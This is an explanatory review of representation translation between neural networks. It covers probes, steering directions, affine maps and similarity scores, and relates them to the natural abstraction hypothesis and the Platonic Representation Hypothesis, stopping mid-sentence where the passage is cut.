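# How many examples it takes to map one neural network's concepts onto another's

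## What is mapped, what counts as an example, and how similarity is scored

A neural network represents its inputs as lists of numbers. Two networks trained separately produce different lists for the same input, even when both handle it equally well. Research on translating between networks seeks a *map*, a function that turns one network's numbers into the other's. With a good map, someone who knows how one language model represents sentiment or truthfulness can reuse that knowledge when studying another. The amount of data needed to find a map also bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of learner come to use the same concepts because the structure of the world leads them to. If the hypothesis holds, a handful of examples might be enough to line up two networks. But "example", "concept" and "similar" each have several meanings in this literature, and the number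 of examples needed depends on which meanings are used.

### Activations and their coordinates

A network computes in layers, each of which produces new numbers from those of the layer before. The vector of numbers at one layer for one input is an *activation*, and its length is the *width* of the layer, several thousand in language models of moderate size. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one activation per token at every layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) transferred concepts between three language models, using the activation at the last token of each text, a little under halfway through the layers. In these models, that activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every block up to that layer.

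The 17th number in one network's activations need not correspond to the 17th number in another's. Suppose the next stage of a network uses the activation $h$ only through a weight matrix $W$, by computing $Wh$. For any rotation $Q$, we can replace $h$ by $Qh$ and $W$ by $WQ^\top$. Since $Q^\top Q = I$, the product $WQ^\top Qh$ equals the old $Wh$, so the network behaves the same even though its coordinates have changed. The random starting point of a training run largely determines which of these equivalent versions it reaches. Layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number separately have less of this freedom, but the running sum in a language model has no preferred axes. Consistent with this, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment was encoded across many coordinates rather than a few.

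Models also differ in width and in the scale of their activations. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class, and found about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's would be meaningless even if the two vectors had the same number of coordinates.

### One concept, three definitions

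A *concept* is, loosely, a property of inputs that a network's activations distinguish. Sentiment is a convenient case because researchers have defined it in at least three ways.

A concept can be defined by a set of labelled examples. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Such labels don't depend on any particular network, so they don't need to be mapped from one network to another.

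A concept can also be a direction in activation space. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activation over negative texts from the average over positive texts, which gives the *mean difference*. A direction $w$ can be used as a *probe*, a simple classifier that gives each activation $h$ the score $w^\top h$ and counts a high score as "positive". It can also be used as a *steering direction*, which an experimenter adds to the activations while the model runs to push the output towards praise or complaint.

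It can also be a learned feature, which is a direction that an algorithm finds in the activations without any labels. For example, Tigges and colleagues took a small language model's activations for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, split them into two groups with a clustering algorithm, and used the line between the group centres as the direction.

These definitions agree only roughly. Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction in five ways. Two used labels (the mean difference and a logistic-regression probe), two did not (clustering and principal component analysis), and the last trained a direction for its effect on the model's output. The cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and close to 0 for random ones in a space this large, ranged from 0.99 between the two label-based directions to 0.73 between the clustering and output-trained directions. Tigges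 and colleagues took all five for noisy approximations of a single direction, which is reasonable on the cosines alone. But the directions differed more in their effects on the model. In a larger model, they swapped the component along each direction between a positive and a negative film review. The swap reversed the model's verdict in 53.5% of cases with the output-trained direction, 16.8% with the logistic-regression direction, and 14.8% with the clustering direction. Yet in the small model, logistic regression was better at classifying individual words, with 89% accuracy against 86% for the output-trained direction.

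A good probe can be a mediocre steering direction. Let the means of two classes differ by $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$, and let the spread within each class have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, with no correlation. The means differ equally in both coordinates, but the second is much noisier, so the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of $\Delta\mu$ by its variance and uses $w \propto (1, \tfrac19)$. If the spread is Gaussian, this probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 77% of the time, compared with 67% for the mean difference. This probability is the *AUROC*, the usual score for probes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a push along $(1, \tfrac19)$ moves the second coordinate only a ninth as far as the first, so it does not take a negative text to where the positive ones are.

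Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect along a continuous range of directions between such a noise-adjusted probe and the plain mean difference. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but steering worked best nearer the mean difference for both concepts in all three models. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference. Other directions steered sentiment better than both, but much of their advantage disappeared when probing and steering used the same texts.

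A concept's direction can be stable across contexts and still account for only a minority of the difference between two texts with opposite labels. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up 221 events with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. Averaged over events, the positive-minus-negative difference pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience (median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98). For an individual pair of texts, that shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared difference. Some of the rest must come from incidental wording, because a complaint and a compliment cannot use identical words, but not all of it does, since the remainder still predicted tone and audience better than a shuffled-label baseline. Mapping only the shared direction into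 another network would therefore transfer what sentiment has in common across tones and audiences, but omit most of what changes in the activations when a text turns from praise to complaint.

### Mapping a whole space or one concept

An affine map from model A to model B has the form

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b,$$

where $M$ has one row for each coordinate of B and one column for each coordinate of A. For two models of width 4,000 that makes sixteen million numbers. Once someone has fitted them, any concept known in A can travel. A steering direction is a displacement, so $M$ applies to it directly and the offset $b$ cancels. A probe goes by a different route. Take the map in the reverse direction, $h_A \approx M' h_B + b'$, and substitute it into the probe's score:

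$$w^\top h_A \approx (M'^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant}.$$

So the probe for B is $M'^\top w$, which in general differs from $Mw$.

Carrying over a single concept is a much smaller job. The result is one vector, here a few thousand numbers, and the map can be badly wrong in every direction the concept doesn't use. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 13 to 47% of the variance in the target's activations on the texts that carried the concepts, yet the probes transferred through them kept most of their accuracy. One can also skip the map and train a new probe in B on labeled texts, without using A. Translation saves effort only if it takes less work than training that new probe.

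### Three kinds of example

Each of these routes uses a different kind of data. A *paired input* is either one input that both models process or two known counterparts, such as a photograph and its caption, with one given to each model. Nobody has to say whether any concept is present. A *concept label* is a person's or another model's judgment of whether a concept is present in an input. An *unpaired input* goes to only one model and has no known counterpart for the other.

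For two language models, pairs are much easier to get than concept labels, because any sentence can be run through both models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted each map on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. They used labels to find the directions in the source model and, in the target model, to choose one tuning constant and test the result. A new concept would need new labels but could use the same map.

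An image model cannot take a sentence as input, so each pair linking it to a text model requires a picture that someone has described. CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together, used 400 million such pairs. In biology, some pairs are impossible to collect. *Jointly Embedding Multiple Single-Cell Omics Measurements* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two measurements that each cut up a cell's DNA, so they cannot both be performed on the same cell.

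Unpaired inputs are plentiful in most of these settings and easy to leave out of the count. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) aligned vision models with language models using no pairs. It split a collection of 82,783 captioned photographs in half, then gave the images from one half to the vision model and the captions from the other half to the language model. The method therefore used about 41,000 unpaired inputs on each side. "Few examples" is meaningful only when the kind of example is specified, and two results described that way may have little in common.

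### Accuracy and learning curves

"Enough" examples means enough to reach some accuracy, and the measure depends on the job. For a probe, AUROC is the natural choice, but a raw value does not separate a poor translation from a concept that the target model represents poorly in the first place. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the carried probe with the target's own and subtracted chance from both:

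$$\rho = \frac{R_{\text{carried}} - \tfrac12}{R_{\text{own}} - \tfrac12},$$

where $R$ is the AUROC in the target model. If the target's own probe reaches 0.97 and the carried one 0.90, then $\rho = 0.40/0.47$, or 85% of the above-chance AUROC retained. In their experiments the share lay between 81 and 91%. The ratio flatters a little near the ceiling, where large differences in separation shrink to small differences in AUROC. Measured by the distance between the two classes in units of their spread, the same probes kept 65 to 79%. AUROC also depends only on rank order. A carried probe can sort texts perfectly and still need a few labels in the target to show where "negative" ends and "positive" begins.

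For a map of the whole space, the usual test is retrieval. Push an input's activation through the map $f$ and ask how many candidates lie closer to the result than the true counterpart does. Liu and colleagues introduced the *fraction of samples closer than the true match*, FOSCTTM for short, on single-cell data. Schnaus and colleagues write it for $p$ test pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ as

$$\text{FOSCTTM} = \frac{1}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \lVert f(x_i) - y_j \rVert < \lVert f(x_i) - y_i \rVert \,\big].$$

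On this score, 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Over 21 combinations of an image model and a language model, the method without pairs averaged 0.154, while CLIP scored 0.0006. With 40,504 candidates, this means about 6,200 wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one for the average image, against about 24 for CLIP. A map that is useless for finding a caption can still help distinguish broad categories, such as ships and horses. On average, the maps without pairs put 47% of small photographs into the right one of ten classes, where guessing would give 10%.

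A *learning curve* plots such a score against the number of examples. Let $\text{err}(n)$ be the average error, over random draws, of a map fitted on $n$ examples of a stated kind. The number needed for a target error $e$ is

$$n(e) = \min\{\, n : \text{err}(n) \le e \,\},$$

and a method is more sample-efficient than another *at* $e$ if its $n(e)$ is smaller. The target matters because curves cross. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) there are two ways of fitting a rotation between the same image model and language model from $k$ pairs, one on the models' own features and one on features pooled from a collection of networks. The pooled version has the lower error only from 200 pairs onwards. Someone content with a rough alignment would call the plain version more efficient, and someone who wanted a precise one would choose the pooled version. Nor need $n(e)$ be finite. Schnaus and colleagues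 gave seven earlier methods up to 1,000 pairs and asked when each would match the accuracy of their own method with none. Six needed between 100 and 500 pairs, and one never got there.

### Three similarity scores

The other quantity in the argument is how alike two networks are before anyone fits a map. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices of the two networks' activations on the same $n$ inputs, with row $i$ of each corresponding to input $i$ and the mean subtracted from every column. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) collects the formulas for commonly used similarity scores, three of which recur throughout this literature.

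*Linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment) is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other. Rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale leave it unchanged. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive the same number from probes. Draw a random target value for every input, fit the best linear readout in each network under a penalty on large weights, and measure how well the two readouts agree; CKA is the normalised average of that agreement over all such targets. Most random targets correspond to nothing that anyone would call a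 concept, so the average can be high while some particular concept fares badly.

The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* is the mismatch left after the best rotation or reflection,

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F .$$

The minimum has a closed form. If the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the best $Q$ is $VU^\top$. This formula assumes that both sets have the same width. Unlike CKA, the minimum changes with overall scale unless both sets are first normalized to the same size.

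The *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score* compares neighbourhoods. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_Y(i)$ the same in the second, then

$$\text{mKNN}(X, Y) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Any distortion that preserves who is near whom leaves it unchanged, however much it alters the distances.

Four points are enough to see the differences. Suppose the first network places four inputs at the corners of a rectangle, $(1,2)$, $(1,-2)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, and the second places them at the same corners after one simple change.

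| Change in the second network | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | mKNN, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by any angle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every coordinate doubled | 1 | 4.47 | 1 |
| First coordinate tripled | 0.62 | 4 | 0 |
| Second coordinate multiplied by ten | 0.97 | 36 | 1 |

For the tripled coordinate, $X^\top Y$ has 12 and 16 on its diagonal, $X^\top X$ has 4 and 16, and $Y^\top Y$ has 36 and 16. CKA is therefore $(144 + 256)/(\sqrt{272}\,\sqrt{1552}) \approx 0.62$. The neighbour score falls to zero because the short side of the rectangle has become the long one, which gives every corner a new nearest neighbour. Yet dividing one coordinate by three translates exactly between the two networks, and three of the four pairs are enough to fix the affine map that places the fourth without error. Multiplying the other coordinate by ten is a larger stretch but barely lowers CKA, since most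 of the variation already lay along that coordinate. A low score can thus reflect a difference that a linear map removes exactly. Theory is needed to establish what a high score guarantees.

The scores also have different chance levels. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected neighbour score for unrelated networks is $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.001 for ten neighbours among 10,000 inputs but a third in the example above. The chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. Two unrelated networks with 1,000 independent coordinates each would score about 0.5 when compared on 1,000 inputs. Some estimators correct for this, and Schnaus and colleagues used one.

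All three formulas require row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ to belong to the same input, so measuring similarity also requires pairs. Schnaus and colleagues computed their scores on 10,000 pairs, ten times the largest number they gave any method for fitting a map. They say there is not yet a reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two networks are similar enough to align.

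## The natural abstraction hypothesis and what it predicts about translation

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, is about which concepts a learner acquires and does not specify how the learner encodes them. Concluding that a few examples are enough to translate between networks therefore requires further premises, some much better supported than others.

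### Three claims about the world and its learners

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first, *abstractability*, is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech. The third, *convergence*, is that many kinds of learner end up using roughly the same summaries.

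A ten-gram steel gear in a gearbox contains about $10^{23}$ atoms, and a full description of it gives a position and a velocity for each. But the jostling of individual atoms averages out over short distances, so predicting what happens at the far end of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. A mechanic would use that angle too, and a network trained on films of gearboxes would presumably come to represent it.

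Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and hoped to prove theorems about convergence. One of his early simulations tested only abstractability. He built a random network of variables linked by linear equations with Gaussian noise, then chose two distant regions of 110 variables each. The covariance between the regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. The simulation could not test whether such low-dimensional summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

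Translation from few examples depends on a further claim, that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work, explains this with the gear example. One learner could track the gear's speed and its temperature while another tracked a weighted sum of the two, and the weights could take any value. If abstractions are discrete, most learners track speed and temperature separately, and very few track mixtures. Wentworth used this claim to explain how one person can work out what another means by a word without an enormous number of examples. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) similarly argues that babies learn words from so few examples that they must have largely worked out the candidate meanings beforehand.

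If concepts are discrete, a learner may need only a few examples to identify the one a new word refers to. Suppose the learner already has a million candidate concepts and hears, for one object after another, whether the word applies. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, twenty answers leave a single one, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. But the learner is only attaching a label to a concept of its own, which requires no map from the speaker's activations to its own. The example of the babies therefore supports the claim that labelling takes few examples more directly than the claim that learning a map does.

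### Useful abstractions and unique ones

John Maxwell commented that Wentworth's proposal could be read as either of two hypotheses. The *useful* abstraction hypothesis is that low-dimensional summaries exist and are good enough for prediction. The *unique* abstraction hypothesis adds that there is only one natural set of them, so a person and a machine will use the same ones. Maxwell accepted the first and doubted the second. He argued that different languages, academic fields and rival scientific schools describe the same phenomena with different concepts, even though the people using those concepts have nearly identical brains.

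Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigation. On a voyage between two islands, the navigators picture a third, reference island and track its position relative to the stars. The reference island is sometimes imaginary, so it can't be an emergency refuge, as some anthropologists thought. The navigators had great difficulty understanding a map drawn from above. Translating between the two groups' concepts was difficult even though both sets of concepts worked for crossing the same sea.

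Wentworth answered that needs, tools and experience determine which abstractions a mind learns, but not which ones are available to learn. People who have never encountered snow lack the concept, but would soon acquire it in a cold place. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth (2022) therefore describes learners as converging on *subsets* of a common set of summaries. For any given pair of learners, this is weaker than uniqueness, since their subsets may overlap very little.

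The two hypotheses predict different patterns of error in maps between networks. If abstractions are unique, nearly every concept in one capable network should have a counterpart in the other, and a good map should translate nearly all of them. If abstractions are merely useful, a map should do well on the concepts that both networks learned and badly on the rest, however many examples are used to fit it. An average over all concepts would hide this difference, so a test has to score each concept separately. Even without uniqueness, Maxwell was optimistic that an AI system could learn enough useful abstractions for ours to be among them, and few enough for people to search through. But someone would still have to supply labels or pairs to establish which of the machine's concepts is the human one.

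### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner's concept must be a function of another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with a *latent*, an unobserved variable in the agent's model. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of any latent Bob might use that fully accounts for the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

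That proviso is the *mediation* condition. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates if the two parts are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other condition is *redundancy*, which requires that either part alone is enough to determine the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the molecular states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either state alone is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and given the temperature, $X_1$ provides almost no further information about $X_2$.

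Wentworth and Lorell prove that every latent that mediates determines every latent that is redundant. In the exact case, suppose that Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, so that hers equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. When Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary. Alice's latent is therefore constant whenever Bob's is fixed, which makes it a function of Bob's. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

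Conversely, under these assumptions, only natural latents come with the guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, and Alice's latent can be a function of each one separately only if it is redundant.

The theorem tolerates some error. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

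$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell work through a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, and the majority side is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually agree. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. So by the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, compared with the full bit of uncertainty at the start.

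These bounds partly answer one of Jenner and colleagues' objections, that Wentworth's earlier results concerned the limit of infinite distance. A theory of everyday concepts has to work at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could matter in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed and said the finite case had proved harder than he expected.

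Their objection to the choice of variables still stands. Suppose that two particles are either both near position $+1$ or both near $-1$. Either position is then enough to work out whether the pair is on the positive side. If we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, the redundancy is gone, because the separation is close to zero in both cases and only the centre differs. Wentworth replied that cause and effect are local in our universe, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing it up. One reviewer was not persuaded, because it seemed perfectly reasonable to describe even many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it.

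Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on some division into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Two language models trained on similar text come reasonably close to this. An image model and a language model observe different variables, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, which he presents as a theory of concepts, belongs to the same line of research. The Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, lists it alongside natural latents in its *Natural abstractions* entry. The shared aim is to explain how systems learn concepts, how those concepts organise their understanding, and how to translate between collections of concepts.

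### An experiment for comparing two networks

Wentworth proposed a pragmascope, a program that would take in a trained network, and perhaps its data, and return the natural summaries the network has learned. He did not yet know what form the output should take. He expected the earliest experiments to avoid that question by translating what one network had learned into the terms of another, and he proposed a way to do this.

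The procedure starts with two networks of different architectures, trained on the same data until both reach zero training loss. Such networks usually have more parameters than they need, so there is a valley of parameter settings with zero loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $L$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$. Across the valley, the loss rises most steeply along the eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues, and Wentworth treated these as the directions that hold what the network has learned.

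Next, for each steep direction in the first network, find a small change $dx$ in the training data that would move the trained parameters that way. The two changes satisfy

$$H\, d\theta = -\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}\, dx .$$

The final step is to apply the same $dx$ to the second network's training data and compute how its parameters would move. Wentworth predicted that they would move along the second network's steep directions.

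The training data serve as a shared reference here, so there is no need to fit a map from one set of parameters to the other. But because the calculation uses the whole training set, even a clear success would not show that a few examples are enough.

In the discussion below *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth reported trying the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, without clear success. A handful of images that the network misclassified or barely got right dominated all the effects, and the pattern he had predicted hardly mattered. A commenter objected that two networks with zero loss on the same data must behave very similarly, and that this alone would make their Hessians similar. Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar Hessians, because the Hessian also depends on how each parameter affects the output, but it would make a match more likely even between networks with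 different internals.

Wentworth had better results with networks that generate an image from an input vector. He found inputs for which two such networks produced approximately the same image, then used a singular value decomposition to find the ways small changes to the input could alter each image. These were roughly the same for both networks. He described the work as rough heuristic testing. He also compared the networks' effects on pixels, which both use by construction, so the comparison did not test whether a simple map relates their internal coordinates.

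### From shared concepts to cheap translation

The hypothesis suggests an argument about sample efficiency, which can be set out in four steps:

1. Good predictors of the same world learn the same concepts.
2. They encode those concepts in such a way that a simple map, for instance an affine one, relates the two encodings.
3. A few examples are enough to fix a simple map.
4. Translation between good predictors is therefore cheap, and finding it cheap is evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

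Wentworth claimed only the first step in roughly this form. He expected different minds to be able to specify the same concepts precisely, and he proposed translation between networks as an early experiment. The affine map and the small number of paired inputs are a reconstruction of what would make such translation easy. The fourth step has a precedent in Wentworth and Lorell, who cite the babies and the successful merging of separate neural networks as evidence that minds converge.

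#### Do good predictors learn the same concepts?

No theorem shows that different neural networks converge on the same abstractions. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that none of Wentworth's results implied any form of convergence, or showed that abstractions are discrete or low-dimensional. Wentworth largely agreed, and conceded that he had been overexcited when he called the low-dimensional claim basically proven. The theorem about natural latents doesn't show convergence either, because it assumes that the agents already have the relevant latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition that a predictor with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that mediate between the parts of a system. Evidence for convergence has to come from measurements, such as those behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which claims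 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared way of representing the world.

#### Does a simple map relate the encodings?

This is the least supported step. The theorem is about information, but two variables can carry the same information in forms that are very hard to convert from one to the other. Jenner and colleagues give the extreme case of a one-way permutation, which scrambles a variable in a way that is easy to compute but cryptographically hard to undo. The result keeps all the original information, but nobody can recover the original variable from it in practice.

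The proof of the theorem contains a less exotic example, in which Bob uses the raw observation $X_1$ as his latent. If $X_1$ is a photograph and Alice's latent is whether there is a dog nearby, the function that translates Bob's latent into hers is a dog classifier. The theorem guarantees that this function exists, but learning it may take as many examples as training an image classifier from scratch.

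An affine map can fail to translate between two networks' encodings even when each encoding has only two numbers. Let $c$ be a concept and $u$ another feature, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose network A stores $(c, u)$ and network B stores $(u, cu)$.

| Concept $c$ | Feature $u$ | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
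| $+1$ | $-1$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $(-1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |

Each activation determines the other exactly. In A, the first coordinate is a perfect probe for $c$. In B, the positive cases lie at opposite corners of a square, and every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An affine map from B to A recovers $u$ but gives no information about $c$, however many pairs it is fitted on. Multiplying B's two coordinates gives $c$, and a lookup table would need only four pairs, one for each row. Linear CKA between the two networks is 0.5, because only one of the two features is linearly encoded in both. The number of examples needed for translation therefore depends on the family of maps as well as on what the networks have in common.

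When a commenter on Wentworth's Pragmascope proposal objected that a network might contain the information about a concept without storing it in a convenient form, Wentworth pointed to his earlier mathematical work, which suggested otherwise. By the time of the 2023 review, he had told Jenner and colleagues that the proof he had hoped for was wrong, and he put the chance that the statement itself was false at 80%. He accepted their objection about encoding and said it had become his main topic of work. The theory therefore gave no particular reason to expect what Sadeghi and Becker discovered empirically in the language models they studied, which is that affine maps could transfer probes between them with most of the probes' accuracy intact.

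#### Are a few examples enough?

The hypothesis does not predict how many examples translation takes. A reader of *The Pragmascope Idea* asked Wentworth for a proof that learners can acquire the kind of concepts he describes from a reasonable number of samples. He replied that this was the wrong question, because a concept can be easy to learn without being one that most learners converge on. That is true, but it leaves the theory without an account of how many samples learning takes. Wentworth and Lorell likewise claim only that translation is possible in principle, and say that agents still have to discover which words refer to which latents, which is hard.

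Discreteness matters less for a map of the whole space than for word learning, where it made a few examples seem enough. If one network represents a gear's speed and temperature and another represents their sum and difference, a linear map converts one pair of numbers into the other. The twenty-answer calculation needs a list of separate candidates in the target network, and there is no such list when fitting a map of the whole space. A few examples are then enough only if the activations or the map have further structure, which is a question for the theory of fitting maps.

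#### Would cheap translation be evidence for the hypothesis?

Let $N$ be the hypothesis and $T$ the observation that translation between two networks is cheap. By Bayes' rule, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of $N$ by

$$\frac{P(T \mid N)}{P(T \mid \text{not } N)} .$$

The denominator is large whenever something other than natural abstractions would have made translation possible from few examples. Shared architecture could do this by favouring the same encodings, and shared training data could do it by supplying the same categories. Maxwell observed that a learner trained on pictures with English captions has to learn the concepts of English speakers to predict the captions. Two language models trained on much of the same web text might similarly agree because both learned from the people who wrote it.

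Suppose, for illustration, that if the hypothesis is true, there is a 0.9 probability that translation needs only a few examples. If two networks were trained on the same text, that probability might be 0.8 even if the hypothesis is false, so finding that a few examples are enough would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by only about 1.1. If the networks had different architectures and no training data in common, the probability under a false hypothesis might be 0.2, and the same finding would multiply the odds by 4.5. Wentworth's proposed experiment varies the architecture but keeps the data fixed, so it rules out shared architecture as an alternative explanation but not shared data.

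The result is also ambiguous when translation needs many examples. The networks may have different concepts, which is possible if abstractions can be useful without being unique, or they may have the same concepts in encodings that the chosen map cannot relate. In the four-row example, an experimenter who tried only affine maps would conclude that network B lacks the concept $c$, even though a probe that could multiply two coordinates would find it every time.

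## Whether independently trained models converge

The argument that a few examples are enough to map one network's concepts onto another's starts from the premise that good predictors of the same world learn the same concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this premise for neural networks, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. Several groups have since reanalysed the evidence, often using the same models and the same thousand or so captioned images, and they disagree about what converges.

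### The original evidence and a proposed cause

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They compared the layers of each pair of models with the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, using ten neighbours, and kept the pair's highest score. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores. The hypothesis rests on this trend because agreement is modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, obtained a score of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model on the same data. This means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

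Explanations of the trend usually appeal to shared training data, scale and similar objectives. Huh and colleagues also suggested a more specific mechanism. Suppose a network learns to give a large inner product to things that occur together and a small one to random pairs. With no limit on its capacity, the network that minimises this loss satisfies

$$\langle f(x_1), f(x_2) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_1, x_2)}{P(x_1)P(x_2)} + C .$$

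The *pointwise mutual information* of two items is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. If the inner product of a network's representations of two items equals this quantity up to a constant, two networks that observed the same co-occurrences would have the same inner products up to a constant. If the constants also matched, a rotation or reflection would align the two sets of representations exactly.

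In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) doubt that this explains the trend. Co-occurrences may differ between datasets and between images and text. A representation with about 4,000 coordinates can reproduce a table covering billions of items only if the table is approximately low-rank, and they know of no evidence that it is. It is also unclear why the formula should apply to ordinary language models, which train on a different objective.

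### Correcting similarity scores for chance

Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and Gröger and colleagues showed that both properties raise similarity scores even between unrelated networks. Width raises the chance level of CKA because wider networks have more small accidental correlations between coordinates, and these add up.

Depth affects the reported score because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and the maximum of more noisy numbers tends to be higher. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The effect grows slowly. Gröger and colleagues' bound on the excess over the mean is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs, so quadrupling the pairs in this example raises the bound by about a tenth.

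Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image is paired with the caption of some other image, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. The same shuffle applies to every layer. Many shuffles give a distribution of scores for mismatched data, and its 95th percentile (computed with the observed score included) serves as the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

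$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left( \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0 \right),$$

which is 0 when the real pairing does no better than the threshold and 1 when the match is perfect.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered linear CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by performance from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. SVCCA, which compares the main directions of variation in two networks after matching them linearly, also lost its trend. The neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and named this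 the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

### When calibration removes a trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself can remove the trend in CKA. For a single pair of layers compared on $m$ inputs, the average CKA after shuffling is

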